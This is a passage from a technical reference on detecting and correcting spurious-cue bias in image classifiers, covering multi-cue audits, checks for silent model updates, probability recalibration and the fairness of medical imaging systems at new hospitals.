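With background labels alone, accuracy fell by 17 points on cars with a misleading object. Testing only the background, or only the group in which both cues disagree, would have shown an improvement.

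Alavi's voting model explains how this can happen even if the second cue's weight doesn't change. Suppose the car's appearance has a vote of 2.20 and each of the two cues, the background and the object, has a vote of 2.94. If only the object votes for the wrong class, the background happens to cancel it out, and the car's appearance decides correctly. Without the background's vote, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the classifier gets the car wrong. The same thing can happen when a user subtracts a cue from the scores or masks it in the image, although neither changes the classifier.

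Alavi tested this on bird photographs with two cues, the background and a watermark. Training that removed the influence of the background lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training that removed the influence of the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy would not have revealed either loss, because it rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after the background correction and to 85.8% after the watermark correction.

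When a method infers the bias from a network's errors, the cue it corrects can depend on a setting such as how long that network was trained. In ordinary training on UrbanCars, the network first relied on the background and then increasingly on the object. When JTT took its errors from a network trained for one pass through the data, the accuracy drop for misleading backgrounds shrank from 15.3 to 8.1 points, and the drop for misleading objects grew from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, the background drop grew to 23.3 points and the object drop shrank to 5.3.

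The user should list every suspected cue and measure accuracy on images where only that cue conflicts with the correct label, and on images where all the cues do. If there are too few such images, the user can edit one cue at a time and compare how much the logit changes before and after the correction. Counting changed answers is less reliable because editing one cue may not change an answer that other cues also support. In one of Alavi's experiments with eight cues, a test that counted changed answers detected none in three of five runs, while a test based on the scores detected all eight.

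A list of suspected cues is never complete. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests confirm that a model avoids known cues, not that it relies on meaningful features. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, which hardly anyone would have listed as a suspected cue. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training meant to reduce reliance on texture slightly strengthened the watermark's effect on the carton class. The corrected classifier's remaining errors may have a different cause, so it makes sense to repeat the error sorting described at the start of this reference.

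### Checks after release

A provider can replace its model without telling anyone. The user can check for this by sending the service the same set of about 200 labelled images every week, with 50 from each group. The same model should return the same scores, apart from rounding, so any larger change suggests an update. Small updates are harder to detect if the service returns only the predicted class. An update that changes 1% of the answers would leave all 200 unchanged about 13% of the time, so the set should include many borderline images.

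An update to the classifier can make a good correction harmful. The correction for men in the earlier example added 2.72 to the "blond" logit. Suppose the provider then removes the gender bias, and the new model gives a dark-haired man a "blond" score of 10%. The old correction would raise that score to 63%, and he would be misclassified as blond. After any update, the user should switch off the correction, test the new model on the panel, and recalibrate if the bias is still there.

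A changed population can affect the results even if the model stays the same. If only the group sizes change, the user can recalculate overall accuracy from the old group accuracies and each group's new share of the population. If the images look different, the old group accuracies no longer apply. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a general hospital adopting a system from a children's hospital. Adults differ from children in anatomy and disease rates, so the system needs a new audit, but the general hospital often has no expert labels for its own scans.

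Probabilities can also drift from the true frequencies. The user can check them by taking 100 recent images with scores around 70% and counting how many belong to the class. Anything from 61 to 79 is compatible with accurate scores. The user should check men and women separately. If the class has become rarer but its images look the same, the user can correct the scores with the same kind of rescaling as in the Rule Eraser, by multiplying each class's score by its new share of the images, dividing by its old share, and making the results add up to 1 again. If a disease falls from 15% of patients to 5%, a score of 60% becomes about 31%.

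Hospitals that run these checks only on recorded diagnoses can overlook missed cases, because patients with a positive result usually get further tests, while those with a negative result may go home. Following up a random sample of patients with negative results avoids this.

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) provides the best evidence on new sites. It reports results for many chest X-ray classifiers that were trained on one dataset, MIMIC-CXR, and tested on datasets from elsewhere. For every combination of disease and patient attribute, classifiers that performed better overall on the original data also performed better on the new data. Fairness on the original data had no consistent relationship with fairness on the new data across these combinations, although the correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and differences between age groups.

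A vendor's figures from another hospital are therefore some evidence of accuracy but weak evidence that the gap between groups will be small. The study compared trained classifiers, not corrections to a finished one, and nobody appears to have tested the Rule Eraser or Multiaccuracy Boost at a second hospital. So before relying on either correction, a hospital should label a sample of its own scans, with at least 50 from each group.
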